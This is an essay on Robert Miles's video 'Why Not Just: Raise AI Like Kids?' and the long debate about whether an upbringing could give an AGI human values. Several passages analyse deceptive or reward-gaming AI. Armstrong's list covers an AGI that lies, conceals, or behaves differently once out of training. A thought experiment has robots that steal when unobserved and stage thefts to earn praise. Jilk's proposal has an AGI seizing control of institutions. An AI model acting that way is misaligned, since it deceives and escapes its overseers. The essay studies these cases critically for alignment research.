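# "Why Not Just: Raise AI Like Kids?": Robert Miles's 2017 video and the argument it makes

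## The idea of raising a machine like a child, before 2017

"Why Not Just: Raise AI Like Kids?" is a YouTube video of about five minutes, published in 2017 by Robert Miles, who makes explainers about AI safety. It responds to an idea that many people come up with on their own, that engineers might give a powerful AI human values the way parents bring up a child to be decent. Miles thinks this wouldn't work, because evolution has equipped children to learn from their parents, and a machine lacks that ability unless someone builds it in. *Analogy of AI Alignment as Raising a Child*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested the same comparison, and a reader replied with a link to the video. Both the idea and Miles's objection to it are much older than the video.

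The AI here is an AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning an AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend or value. The psychologist Alison Gopnik explains it by imagining a robot that acts on its own goals and asking how we could make sure those goals match ours. She thinks we should learn from people who look after children. Many learning systems have a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes and so determines which behaviour training strengthens. The idea of raising an AI relies, more or less openly, on the picture of the mind as a blank slate, which starts without built-in structure and takes its character from experience. Most of the argument is about how much built-in structure a mind actually has.

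### Turing's child machine

The proposal to raise a machine like a child goes back to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), in which the British mathematician Alan Turing also introduced the imitation game, a test of whether a machine can pass for a person in a typed conversation. Turing guessed that a machine would need about a billion binary digits of storage to play the game well. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he calculated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they threw nothing away. He wanted a faster method, which led him to the idea of a child machine.

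Turing attributed the state of an adult mind to its initial state at birth, its education, and its other experience. He suggested writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it to produce an adult one. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets."

Turing's view was close to a blank-slate one, but he only hoped that the child brain contained little mechanism, and he treated the design of the machine's initial state as a separate problem. He divided the work into two closely connected parts, the child program and the education process, and warned against expecting to find a good child machine at the first attempt. The experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, then try another and compare. He likened this to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations,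 and the experimenter's judgement replacing natural selection. He thought this should be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that would fix it. The method assumes that the same teaching will produce different results in different machines.

Turing thought the machine's schooling should include rewards and punishments but could not rely on them alone. He defined both without reference to feelings: a punishment signal makes the machine less likely to repeat what it has just done, and a reward signal makes it more likely. But a pupil who is told only yes or no receives at most one binary digit each time, so a teacher who gave one signal every second would need more than thirty years to fill a store of a billion digits. He therefore wanted other, "unemotional" channels, such as a symbolic language for giving orders.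 He even considered building in a complete system of logical inference, so that the teacher's "Do your homework now" would lead, by a chain of deductions, to the machine starting its homework. This would require much more built-in mechanism than his comparison of a child's mind to a notebook suggests. He had taught a few things to one simple child machine, but his methods were too unorthodox for him to count the experiment a success.

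He also remarked that the teacher will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside the pupil, while still able to some extent to predict its behaviour. Drechsler and Plump (2026) read that remark as describing a central difficulty of modern deep learning. *Formal Raising*, their paper, connects the child machine to a current attempt to revive it for language models.

Turing's proposal did not address whether the grown machine would be morally good. He measured success by the imitation game. He described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher, and added that a very large number of solutions would probably do so. He saw this as convenient because it gave random trials a fair chance of working.

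### From competence to character

In Ted Chiang's novella "The Lifecycle of Software Objects" (2010), human caretakers raise software creatures called "digients" from birth to adolescence, and let them play in the physical world using a robot suit. The philosopher Catherine Stinson observes in *Raising an AI Teenager* that the question of how best to engineer an AI becomes the question of how best to parent one. One of Chiang's caretakers concludes that giving a machine the common sense a person gains from twenty years of living will also take twenty years.

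Researchers who wanted to build AGI had more practical reasons to like the idea. In *Raising AI*, Bieger and colleagues (2014) looked at how methods for teaching humans and animals, such as demonstration, coaching and breaking a task into parts, might carry over to machines. They suggested that a well-raised system might need less native intelligence to reach a given level. Bieger, Thórisson and Wang (2015) connected the idea to safety. They wrote that coding by hand all the knowledge of even a child-like intelligence "borders on the impossible", and that hard mathematical guarantees are out of reach for a fallible system that keeps adapting to an unknown world. If they are right, an AGI will have to learn most of what it knows, and somebody will have to supervise the learning. This is a decent argument for giving an AGI an upbringing, but it has much less bearing on whether the upbringing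 would instil values.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the research group now named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had argued in 2008 that it would not. His argument starts with biology. An animal that grows a thick coat when the weather turns cold needs everything that a permanently furry animal needs, plus a way to sense cold and a connection between the sensor and the fur. This is a conditional response, a disposition to develop differently in different environments, and it takes more inherited machinery than a fixed trait. An onlooker sees only that the fur grew after the weather turned cold, and attributes it to the cold.

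Yudkowsky thinks people make the same mistake about children. Humans tend to return kindness for kindness and hatred for hatred. Natural selection would have favoured this, since creatures that deal with each other repeatedly do well by answering in kind. A lizard raised in a loving household would not return the kindness. Children also don't simply copy what surrounds them. Those who grow up among speakers of a makeshift mixture of languages turn it into a creole, with a full grammar that the mixture lacked. Soviet education, despite its posters and indoctrination, failed to produce selfless workers, because no known upbringing produces that response in humans.

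A kind upbringing acts on machinery that is already in the child. Yudkowsky compares the would-be parent of an AI to a starship captain in an old television story who pries a control lever off an alien ship and expects it to work on his own. People notice upbringing because it varies, but they overlook the machinery because every human they have met has it. A program whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips will still have that goal after a childhood in a loving home.

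Yudkowsky does not deny that the missing response could be built into a computer. He argues that a program that grows up kind if its parents are kind is harder to write than one that is kind regardless. Anyone who could write the harder program could also write the simpler one, and so would have little need of the parents.

That last step drew the most interesting objections. One reader answered that conditions do not always add complexity: a creature that can multiply any two numbers is simpler than one that can multiply every pair except six and thirteen. If moral learning comes with general intelligence, the exceptions might be what needs special machinery. Another complained that Yudkowsky wrote as if programmers would have to enter each disposition line by line, when programs regularly do things that nobody wrote into them. The reply was that unplanned behaviour will certainly occur,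 but nobody has a reason to expect the human kind in particular. This seems right, though a system might still learn something like the human response from data that people produced, a possibility few were considering in 2008.

The economist Robin Hanson asked Yudkowsky whether they could at least agree that a grown AI would depend on the environment of its upbringing. Yudkowsky agreed, but added that it would depend on how the designers had made the child AI depend on its environment. He therefore accepted that upbringing could matter, but rejected trusting it to work on a mind of unspecified design.

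### What good behaviour can hide

Suppose the upbringing seems to work anyway. Stuart Armstrong (2012), in *The challenges of bringing up AIs*, asked how anyone would know. He was responding to designers at that year's AGI conference who hoped to keep their systems safe by bringing them up among people. An AGI that was already clever and had its own values would simply play along until it no longer needed to, he thought, so the serious version of the plan begins with a limited, rather dumb one. Even then, a trainer who sees the conduct of a well-behaved child might be looking at any of these:

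- an AGI that is learning to be friendly
- an AGI that is learning to lie and conceal
- an AGI that will behave completely differently once it is out of the training environment
- an AGI that has formed the wrong categories, of "human" or "suffering" for instance, because its trainers never thought to teach what every person takes for granted

This makes Turing's remark about the many ways to satisfy a teacher seem less encouraging. We usually interpret human children's behaviour charitably, with some justification, because we know roughly what kind of mind produces it.

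Ben Goertzel, who led the AGI project OpenCog, objected in the comments that Armstrong had mistaken his opponents for naive anthropomorphisers. He said his intuition that a loving education would produce a loving OpenCog system came from his understanding of its architecture, which differs in many ways from the brain's. Armstrong asked him which parts of that architecture would distinguish friendliness from the alternatives, and whether he could describe the love he expected without using the word. Goertzel thought this worth doing but said his team was too busy building the system. He did briefly explain that OpenCog stores its goals as explicit objects, with probabilistic links from situations and actions to the goals they serve. Developers could therefore inspect a young system and then watch for bad trends as it matured. He conceded that the links might become hard to understand in a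 complex system.

Yudkowsky joined the same discussion. He thought lying would be the easier danger to catch, assuming a young AI's source code was mostly readable. He worried more that an AI might behave well only in training, or that its concepts might match ours only in the cases someone had checked. His example was a tank detector that works on its training pictures, where every tank is under a cloudy sky, but fails outdoors. A child AI with a similar fault would pass its tests while young and become dangerous after it had surpassed its teachers. His assumption about source code does not hold for today's leading systems, which are neural networks whose goals nobody can read from the code.

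### If the brain is a general learner

Goertzel defended upbringing for one particular design, but Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI and neuroscience, defended it in the mid-2010s for practically any AGI that people are likely to build. He argued that the brain runs fairly simple, general learning algorithms, and that most of an adult mind is software it has acquired. He also argued that the brain is close to the best that any ordinary computer could do on about ten watts. He estimated that it uses about 10^14 switching events a second, while a graphics chip of the time used perhaps 10^18. He concluded that engineers trying to build AGI will end up with something brain-like, and that the methods that raise humans safely will work for it too. In his view, an infant is born without adult values and has only minimal reward circuitry, which starts the process of learning values from adults.

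Critics first challenged the idea of a general learner. They pointed out that calves walk within minutes of birth. Parrots also outdo cats at language tasks despite having much smaller brains, which suggests that evolution gave parrots something more specific than a capacity to learn. But even if Cannell was right about nearly everything to do with learning, we can't infer what a brain cares about from how efficient it is. He himself accepted that a general learner needs reward circuitry with some initial complexity. That circuitry amounts to the innate social drives, the inborn motivations that shape what a child learns from people, and somebody would have to get them right in a machine.

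Sociopaths suggest how exact "right" might have to be. AISafety.info's *Why can't we just make a "child AI" and raise it?* points out that a few changes in genes or environment can produce a person who understands other people's values but has no intrinsic motivation to act on them. One commenter under Armstrong's post had already suggested, as a rule of thumb, that raising an AI can't be counted on to work if it differs from an ordinary human brain by more than a sociopath does. The example counts against Cannell because a sociopath's ability to learn is intact. It is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, since environment is among the causes and upbringing may have done the harm in some cases.

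Cannell was not persuaded, arguing that civilisation endures even though sociopaths exist. Evolution mostly produces people who are not sociopaths, and he reasoned that because it did so without magic, engineers can copy the result. He proposed raising many candidate minds in simulated worlds, with no more than medieval knowledge and no idea that they were in a simulation, and carrying forward only the designs that turned out altruistic. Turing had also proposed an experimenter who would take the place of natural selection, but Cannell's would select for character.

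This kind of selection can only work on what the experimenter can see. A capable sociopath may behave very well in company, and the possibilities on Armstrong's list apply to a simulated childhood as much as to a real one. Cannell answered that a mind that does not suspect a test has no reason to perform for it, so the method depends heavily on how long a growing intelligence would stay fooled. His critics also doubted that there would be time, since a less careful developer could finish first while the simulated childhoods ran. One critic argued that power would be a problem whatever the machine's brain was like, because human upbringing has only ever had to work on people who go on needing other people, and nobody knows how to safely raise a human who could multiply his own abilities and survive without society.

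These exchanges took place among specialists and enthusiasts, but by April 2017 general readers could also find the idea in *Raising Good Robots*, an Aeon essay by the philosopher Regina Rini. She compares the machine to a teenager, an older kind of alien mind whose morals adults have long worried about. Rini accepts that a machine's moral reasons might make no more sense to us than Move 37, the baffling move by the Go program AlphaGo.

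## The 2017 video and its place among popular explainers

Rini's essay in Aeon ran under the claim that we already have a way to teach morals to alien intelligences, namely parenting. Miles's video, released the same year, argues against this. It relies on Yudkowsky's 2008 point about inherited machinery, but Miles was speaking to an audience that might never have heard of a reward function.

### The argument in steps

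1. What a learner takes from an upbringing depends on the structure it already has.
2. Evolution has given children structure for learning language and social norms, and for caring about other people.
3. An AGI will have such structure only if people design it in or train it in.
4. So an upbringing alone would not give an AGI human values.

The first premise is hard to deny. In a comment thread about *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a sceptic said that a rock raised in a loving human family just sits there. When told that the subject was AIs, not rocks, the sceptic made the more useful point that an environment isn't training data until someone specifies how to turn its events into rewards or penalties. A family dinner contains thousands of events, and the dinner itself doesn't determine which of them should change the learner, or in which direction.

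This also helps answer the objection to premise 3 that, since raising an AGI is a kind of training, the upbringing might supply the missing structure by itself. The training can't start without a rule that turns what the parents do into changes in the machine, and whoever writes that rule has already supplied some structure. Someone in the thread suggested the rule engineers use for language models (AI systems trained first to predict text, most of it written by people). That rule scores each guess at the next piece of text. It might turn out to be a good choice, but the engineers would have made that choice instead of the family.

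Premise 2 is an empirical claim and more open to dispute. The same sceptic denied that a child "has to" learn to play well with others, arguing that most children learn because they want to, while some don't. The premise requires only that this motivation be widely shared, not that evolution produced any particular norm. If children got their concern for others almost entirely from general learning, which is close to what Cannell believed, the premise would fail and the conclusion would lose most of its support.

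The conclusion is modest, and its "alone" matches the "just" in Miles's title. A child with all the usual drives still has to hear English to learn it, and an AGI with the right structure might need a good upbringing just as much. The argument also leaves open whether engineers could build that structure or a machine could acquire it through training.

### One household, three learners

Suppose a family brings up a four-year-old girl alongside two robots. One robot's reward function counts the toys in its own box at bedtime, and the other's counts how often its microphone picks up the word "good". The parents treat all three alike. They scold anyone who takes a toy from the baby and say "good" when it is returned. They also praise anyone who shares, and the father shares his lunch in front of everybody.

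| What the parents do | The girl | The toy-counting robot | The praise-counting robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scold a theft and have the toy returned | Dislikes the disapproval, minds the baby's crying, and comes to feel that taking things is wrong | Learns that toys taken in front of a parent go back, and takes them when nobody is looking | Learns that returning a toy earns a "good", and takes more toys so that it can return them |
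| Praise sharing | Enjoys the approval and in time shares without it | Learns nothing, unless praise tends to come with a new toy | Shares when someone is there to praise it, and would do as well with a recording |
| Set an example | Copies her father because she wants to be like him | Learns that the father gives things away, which is useful to know | Copies him if that earns a "good" |

If the first robot takes ten toys in front of the parents, its score doesn't change, because all ten go back, but if it takes them while the parents are out, its score rises by ten. The scolding has therefore taught the robot when to steal. As long as the parents are in the room, it may appear to behave just as the girl does.

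The second robot is more worrying because wanting approval is one of the innate social drives that make upbringing work on children, so a designer might reasonably think of building it in. But a robot with a crude version of that drive and no concern for the baby would stage thefts.

A commenter on *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* wrote that a person's reward function is in their head, and that the outside world supplies only some of its inputs. Parents influence the rewards by many routes, some very indirect, and the result can be the opposite of what they intended, which is why reverse psychology sometimes works. The commenter also reads the genetics of behaviour as showing that ordinary differences in parenting have almost no effect on the kind of adult a child becomes. If this strong reading is right, people who hope to raise an AGI like a child are borrowing a method that affects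 even children less than they suppose. But the claim covers only the typical range of homes, and nobody would expect a child who grew up without people to turn out the same.

### Miles and his channel

Miles studied computer science at the University of Nottingham and began a PhD in AI there. He told the podcaster Liron Shapira in *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator* that as an undergraduate he had come to think that AGI would probably arrive in his lifetime and would not go well by default. He first explained this to a large audience in videos for Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computer science. Its viewers followed him to his own new channel, which by his recollection had a thousand subscribers before it had a thousand views.

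A "Why Not Just" video takes one fix that sounds easy and explains why it isn't enough. Miles told Shapira that he has always made videos answering bad arguments, and that lately he most feels like making ones that begin with something he keeps hearing people say. Raising an AI like a child suits this treatment. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, also addresses the idea in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, where he calls it "perhaps-tempting-but-mistaken". The drawback of the format is that it answers the version of an idea that a viewer might post in a comment. Five minutes leaves little room for a more detailed version like that of Goertzel, who had a particular architecture in mind and reasons for trusting it.

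In *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)* (2021), an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, Miles said that people overestimate how much they have to simplify for a general audience. He told Shapira that the core ideas of AI safety are not complicated, and that a presenter can simplify a great deal without saying anything false. He credits his own skill to practice, much of it spent answering strangers' questions on Reddit and noticing where they got lost or bored. He wants each video to be the best one on its subject, so he releases them slowly. He doesn't depend on advertising because he is funded by donations and a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks from AI.

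Miles also has a theory that "lowbrow" media such as YouTube have more influence than people's citations show, because people who pick up an idea from a video often credit a book, which has more status. This is plausible, and it makes the effect of a video like this one very hard to trace.

Counts of Miles's audience are for his whole channel, and they don't entirely agree. In May 2021 Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, said that some of Miles's technical videos had close to a million views. Soroush Pour, who hosts the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Show, gave a lower figure of about 600,000 views for the top video, along with 145,000 subscribers, for *Education & advocacy for AI safety*, an episode he recorded in November 2023. Greenberg may have been including Computerphile videos. In September 2025 Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch estimated in *How cost-effective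 are AI safety YouTubers?* that people had watched the channel for about 31.6 million minutes. They multiplied views by video length and assumed that an average viewer watches a third of a video. They guessed that ten years of work had cost about a million dollars, or roughly a dollar per half hour of viewing.

Newer explainers have had much larger audiences. AI in Context, a channel of AI documentaries run by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, has a film with more than ten million views.

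### The other side's explainers

In an essay that Quartz published in about 2018, a writer who signs herself Lila argued the opposite to the same general public. She wrote that "creating a safe AI is not that different than raising a decent human", and described AI as a toddler with no parent at home. She wants to teach it to keep an open mind, be fair and be kind, as she teaches her son.

Her proposals involve surprisingly little parenting. Keeping an open mind means companies should share their data, so that systems learn from a more varied sample of people. Fairness means a system should be able to explain its decisions. She cites a Wisconsin case in which a judge gave a long sentence partly because of a computer's risk score that the defence could not examine. These are good ideas, but they are jobs for engineers and regulators and don't depend on a machine responding to anyone as a child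 would.

She has more trouble with kindness. In her heading for it, she writes of forging an "empathy chip", which comes close to granting premise 3, since somebody would have to forge the chip. She suggests that an AI could simulate the consequences of its actions for everyone affected, then apply empathy to the simulation as a final step. That step is the hard part, because an AI could simulate people well without caring about them. The toy-counting robot, for example, could use an excellent simulation of the family to work out when the parents will be in the garden.

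Her example of a bad upbringing is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that was repeating racist remarks from Twitter within a day of its release. She compares it to a teenager who falls in with the wrong friends. But what Tay learned from Twitter users also depended on how Microsoft had built it to learn, and a teenager can respond to a racist remark in ways other than repeating it.

People still suggest raising AI like a child, despite Miles's answer. *Raise a child, not a god*, a 2025 column in the Manila Bulletin, goes back to Turing and recommends raising a genius over building one. De Kai's book *Raising AI* takes up the same theme. A sympathetic reviewer, in *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, agreed with its framing but thought De Kai had misidentified the parents. Melania Trump, the US First Lady, told a White House task force on AI education that "it is our duty to treat AI as we would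 our own children". She seems to have meant watchful supervision, and the Manila columnist was mostly complaining that chatbots bluff and make things up. Miles's argument applies to people who expect an AI's values to come from its upbringing, not to either of those concerns.

### The same answer, retold

Miles later founded AISafety.info, a site that answers common questions about AI safety. It grew out of a bot named Stampy, which he described on Clearer Thinking. The bot collected questions from the comments under his videos and posted them to a chat server, where volunteers discussed them and drafted replies. Other volunteers voted for a draft by putting stamps on it, and once it had enough stamps, Stampy posted it to YouTube. A vote counted for more if the voter's own answers had earned stamps from people who had also earned stamps. Because each person's score depended on everyone else's,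 the software solved for all the scores together as a system of linear equations, with Miles's score fixed at one.

The AISafety.info page about raising a "child AI" explains premise 1 by comparing languages. A child can learn English, French or Chinese, but a cat can't learn English, and it isn't in a child's nature to learn to speak binary. The cat alone would be a poor example, because cats are less intelligent than children and an AGI wouldn't be. The binary example avoids this problem, since the child is intelligent enough but isn't naturally equipped to pick up strings of ones and zeros the way she picks up speech. Children seem able to learn anything their parents speak only because their parents all speak human languages.

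The comparison is weaker on motives. An AGI would probably have no trouble learning to predict what people value, but it might not care, and the page relies on its example of the sociopath to make that point. It ends by mentioning that some organisations are working on systems that learn what people want by cooperating with them, so it doesn't present the problem as hopeless.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are gloomier. In *Can’t we just train it to act like a human?*, a page in the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they mostly argue against the blank slate. They observe that people take an enormous amount of shared behaviour for granted, from love and binocular vision to nostalgia for the music of their youth. A baby shows little of this, but that doesn't mean its brain is simple. They repeat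 Yudkowsky's example of the Soviet attempt to produce selfless citizens, and grant that culture matters, though not enough for that attempt to succeed. They also argue, as AISafety.info does not, that when some children learn to be cruel and others to be kind, both are "oddly human things" that the brain is already disposed towards. So an AGI for which a human upbringing failed need not turn out like a badly brought-up person, and might not resemble a person at all.

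Yudkowsky and Soares also claim more than the four steps can support. They say that an AI built with current methods will end up with values different from ours, while Miles argues only that upbringing would not be enough to prevent this. Their evidence is that ChatGPT has seemed to lead mentally unwell people further into psychosis. That harm is real, but it is weak evidence of what the system values, because something built to win approval, like the second robot, might behave the same way. They address the obvious objection, that chatbots learn by imitating people, in a footnote.

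### Turning the analogy round

In an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum on 19 February 2022, Aaron Scher, who wrote *Analogy of AI Alignment as Raising a Child*, used the analogy to show how difficult alignment is, not to propose a method. His example was a Mormon family who try very hard to raise their children in the faith and sometimes fail. He expected an AGI to have its own goals and wondered whether it would be wrong to impose ours on it, as it may be wrong for parents to impose theirs on their children. He admitted one flaw in the analogy, that children do not become superintelligent.

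James Lucassen replied within an hour and a half with a link to Miles's video and his own summary. In his summary, alignment corresponds to working out how to build a system that "won't destroy the world" when someone tries to raise it like a child, not to raising the child. He was talking about ambitious value learning, the plan of having an AI learn human values well enough to act on them in general. On this view, most of the work comes before the upbringing starts. The parents Scher describes struggle because their child has other ideas, but they did not have to design a child who could be taught at all.

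Another reply quoted Tom Griffiths, from Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem*. Griffiths sees parenthood as a kind of proof of concept for alignment, since civilisation has always had to instil values in "strange, alien, human-level intelligences", our children. Like the line above Rini's essay, this is appealing but depends on the word "alien". Children are the least alien newcomers we could have, and premise 2 gives the reason the method works on them.

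### Whether short explainers change minds

Noah Wilson ran a pilot study of written explainers with 100 people in the United States. Twenty were friends and family, and he recruited the other eighty through Prolific, a website that supplies survey participants. Each person spent about three minutes reading one of four texts about catastrophic risks from AI, then said how it had affected them. Seventy-nine per cent said they were more concerned, including 21 per cent who were much more concerned, and about 80 per cent said they became more supportive of federal regulation.

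Wilson's study can't support his conclusion that public opinion is highly tractable. He had no comparison group who read something else, and he asked people straight after the reading whether it had changed them, a question that invites a polite yes. He never checked whether the change lasted. The moderate effect size he cites (a Cohen's f of 0.228) measures how far the four groups differ from one another here, not how much reading any of the texts changed people's views. A story about gradually losing control to AI did best, and an explanation of how AI systems take their goals literally, the text closest to Miles's usual manner, did worst, but the differences between groups could easily be chance (p = 0.179).

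*Paper Summary* describes a larger study that asked 500 American and Dutch adults to estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century, both before and after they saw an article or a video. The average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent, and videos raised more people's estimates than articles did. Asking twice is better than asking people to describe how their minds changed, though this study didn't follow anyone up either. Video may not always have this advantage. *AI X-risk in the News* reports further tests of news items, in which a Fox News article raised concern by 0.9 points and the video version by 0.7.

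People who already know the field seem harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that AI experts' concern rose slightly after they were given short safety readings, but the rise was too small to distinguish from no effect. Concern also doesn't necessarily lead to action. The Centre for Future Generations tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the worst theme for mobilising them, well behind jobs and children.

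All of this research measured concern or support. Miles's video makes a point about how learning works, which a viewer could fully understand without becoming more worried. A fair test would ask people whether a loving home would make an AI kind, show the video to half of them, and ask everyone again a month later. YouTube's statistics can't replace such a test because, as Martin Percy objected to Chen and Abramovitch's ranking, the site provides no data on whether viewers understood a video or changed their beliefs. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* similarly argues that minutes watched are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act.

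Abramovitch and Chen also asked around fifty people about AI safety creators, and everyone named Miles first. Three said they work in AI safety because of his videos. Another creator in the ranking said Miles was prominent because he was the earliest AI safety YouTuber and is one of the few who show their faces. That could explain why people remember his name, but it is a less convincing explanation for why three of them work in AI safety.

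## Would upbringing work on an AI built like a human brain?

Miles's argument does not rule out raising a machine that has the mental equipment children have. David Jilk and three co-authors proposed such a machine in 2017. Their AGI would be "neuromorphic", meaning it would imitate the essential computations of the human brain. They wanted to bring it up in a loving family, but only after engineers had worked out the basic drives behind human social behaviour and built them in.

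This accepts the premise that an upbringing needs something to work on, but still gives the family a role. Jilk and his co-authors also suspected that drives towards social interaction might be essential for developing intelligence. If so, even builders with no interest in safety would have to include them. That idea seemed more likely in 2017 than it does now, because language models have since become fluent by predicting text.

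Jilk later called this a "devil you know" strategy in *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*, because people have millennia of experience with how children develop morally and none with an alien architecture. A grown AGI would choose its own goals, as our children do, so he doesn't promise obedience. He hopes that one of those goals would be to preserve humanity, much as some people want to protect animals. He also expects that it would have to take some control over human institutions, at least to get hold of the nuclear weapons.

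A commenter asked why the AGI would respond to a caring home the way a well-behaved child does. Another pointed out that a mind can be very close to human and still be severely deluded. A laboratory can dismiss a deluded employee, but it might not be able to stop a deluded AGI that thinks millions of times faster than its staff.

One of the 2017 co-authors has since given up on the approach and now thinks that human social instincts are too tricky to copy reliably, and that people who have them still behave badly outside the society that keeps them in check. Many people who took part in slavery and genocide were not psychopaths, and some went along because they feared for their families. The second objection would apply even if engineers copied the instincts perfectly.

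### Learning and steering

Steven Byrnes has probably done the most to work out what installing the drives would involve. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 3. Two subsystems*, he divides the brain in two. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and the cerebellum, makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain and learns everything from scratch. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that evolution specified. It supplies the reward function, which makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. Byrnes therefore agrees with much of Cannell's case that the brain is a general learner, but he places the source of human values in the Steering Subsystem.

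The steering part can't contain an instruction to be altruistic, because altruism is a concept and concepts belong to the learning part, which has none at birth. The steering part must instead contain simpler circuitry that leads most people to find kind actions worthwhile. Byrnes thinks that even social status is too abstract to be an innate goal, though a drive to feel liked or admired might be innate. *The Ungrounded Alignment Problem* (2024) raises the possibility that people's desire for social acceptance isn't innate at all, since a baby might learn to value certain social cues after noticing that they come before food. If much of human sociability arose this way, engineers would have fewer drives to copy, but they would need a machine that depended on people as a baby does.

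Byrnes's proposal, which he admits is somewhat oversimplified, comes down to this:

> suitable social instincts + suitable life experience = an AGI with pro-social goals and values

He points to people who raise a wolf or a chimpanzee at home from birth, with love and firm boundaries, to show why the experience isn't enough. In these stories, somebody often loses a limb. The example works better than Yudkowsky's lizard because wolves and chimpanzees are social animals that learn a great deal from those around them, but they still don't have human social instincts. A chimpanzee is also less intelligent than a person, but it isn't obvious that a more intelligent one would be gentler.

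### How well anyone understands the instincts

In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), Byrnes compares the reward function to a slot in the source code where programmers can put whatever they want. The wrong code would produce an AGI indifferent to human welfare, and he says nobody knows what the right code is.

Byrnes wants an account of the drive to feel liked that is as exact as the existing account of hunger. One group of neurons in the hypothalamus produces the sensation of hunger and makes food rewarding, and it also reduces fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. He argues in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts* that rodent studies have established that small groups of neurons in the steering part can coordinate innate social behaviour. He is still looking for the human circuits. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), which summarises his programme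 for neuroscientists, explains that an adult's learning subsystem is far too complicated to understand directly, so it makes more sense to study the drives that shaped it.

Byrnes revised his discussion of this in January 2026, drawing on his work from 2025. He now believes that the circuit behind schadenfreude is separate from the one behind compassion for friends, so builders could weaken the first and strengthen the second, perhaps beyond the human range. He expects side effects, and he suspects that some of the kind instincts can't be separated from unkind ones.

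He doesn't expect a complete copy. He thinks a realistic hope is to understand something like the 20 per cent of the circuitry that accounts for 80 per cent of human social behaviour. A partial copy would make the safety argument much harder. If an AGI were within the human range in every respect, we could predict its behaviour by looking at people. An AGI with a fifth of the circuitry, no human body and ten times as many neurons would be well outside that range. Its makers would need a detailed theory of how instincts and experience combine to produce morality, and no such theory exists yet.

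Byrnes pursues the idea anyway. His reason, given in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, is that if humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AGIs probably could too, and if humans can't, we are in trouble whatever we build. The argument holds for sufficiently human-like AGIs, but building one would mean overcoming all the difficulties in the previous paragraph.

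### Growing out of a childhood

Byrnes starts from the assumption that if engineers did get the instincts right, they should then mostly forget about the AGI's childhood, because a brain-like AGI would keep learning afterwards in a world its programmers can't design. Parents often succeed in shaping their children's behaviour at home, but the children then spend years in a distant city and find that other habits and beliefs suit them better.

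Byrnes contrasts two accounts of a child whose parents punish him for stealing. In one, the child develops a lifelong aversion to theft. In the other, which Byrnes thinks is usually closer to the truth, people keep adjusting to whatever their inner reward function favours in their current surroundings. Part of his evidence is that adults slip back into childhood roles when they visit their families for the holidays. The rewards that parents control are also infrequent and poorly targeted. A child who enjoys defiance may get a small inner reward for every defiant thought, hundreds of times a day, while the parents can only withhold dessert now and then.

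Byrnes then partly retracts this, for what seem to me good reasons on his side of the argument.

People who grow up in different cultures and religions end up with systematically different ideas of a good life. Given unlimited time, they might all drift towards whatever suited their dispositions, but an AGI might take irreversible actions long before that. It might also edit its own code and so lock in the desires it had when young. Its childhood could be much stranger than any human's and have stranger effects.

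He thinks a loving family would probably work if the AGI had the right instincts, but he doubts that it would be practical. Silicon chips operate about ten million times faster than neurons. Even if engineers were 10,000 times worse than the brain at running its algorithms in parallel, the AGI would still think 1,000 times faster than a person and could live through twenty years in about a week. But a thousand hours of nonstop conversation with a parent would take six weeks. Developers may also need many attempts, so a team that insisted on real parents could easily lose to one that didn't.

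Byrnes tentatively suggests letting the AGI watch videos instead, which can run at any speed. People tend to adopt the values of those they admire, so programmers might label the characters who deserve admiration and adjust the AGI to admire them, which parents can't do with teenagers. He doesn't know whether this would work.

### A chess program in the family home

Byrnes was also the sceptic who proposed raising a rock, in a reply to Scott Viteri. Viteri had argued that for a sufficiently capable AI, the training data and procedure matter more than the underlying design. He observes that few designs for a mind work well. The most competent AIs have similar architectures, and accurate image classifiers tend to develop the same internal detectors for curves. He infers that capable minds will converge on similar concepts. He expects their values to converge too, because values are built from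 concepts. A machine can't want paperclips, for example, without some idea of a paperclip.

Viteri imagines octopuses that have invented the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. They would first have needed chip factories, supply chains and a world economy, all of which require cooperation on an enormous scale. He would expect such octopuses to have reasonably human values.

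The argument is weak where it moves from concepts to values. Convergence might explain why every capable mind has a concept of suffering, but a torturer needs that concept as much as a nurse does. Viteri admits that a civilisation devoted to paperclips could be extremely well coordinated, and he left the link between cooperation and human values for a later post. He also expects AI to become smart before it becomes wise, and thinks it could kill people in its "teenage years" and regret it afterwards. So even if he is right about the values minds end up with, people would still have to get the AI through that period safely, which is why he says alignment researchers should try to be good parents.

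Byrnes complained that Viteri had never said what the AI was. Byrnes suggested taking AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing against itself, and adding a simple routine that makes it wander around the house until it finds a chess board. It then plays against itself day and night for ten years, while the family brings it up exactly as they would a child. Its mother can talk to it and the other children can invite it to play, but only chess positions affect what it learns. It ends up with excellent intuitions about chess and no human values. This is a better example than the rock because AlphaZero is undoubtedly an AI and a very good learner.

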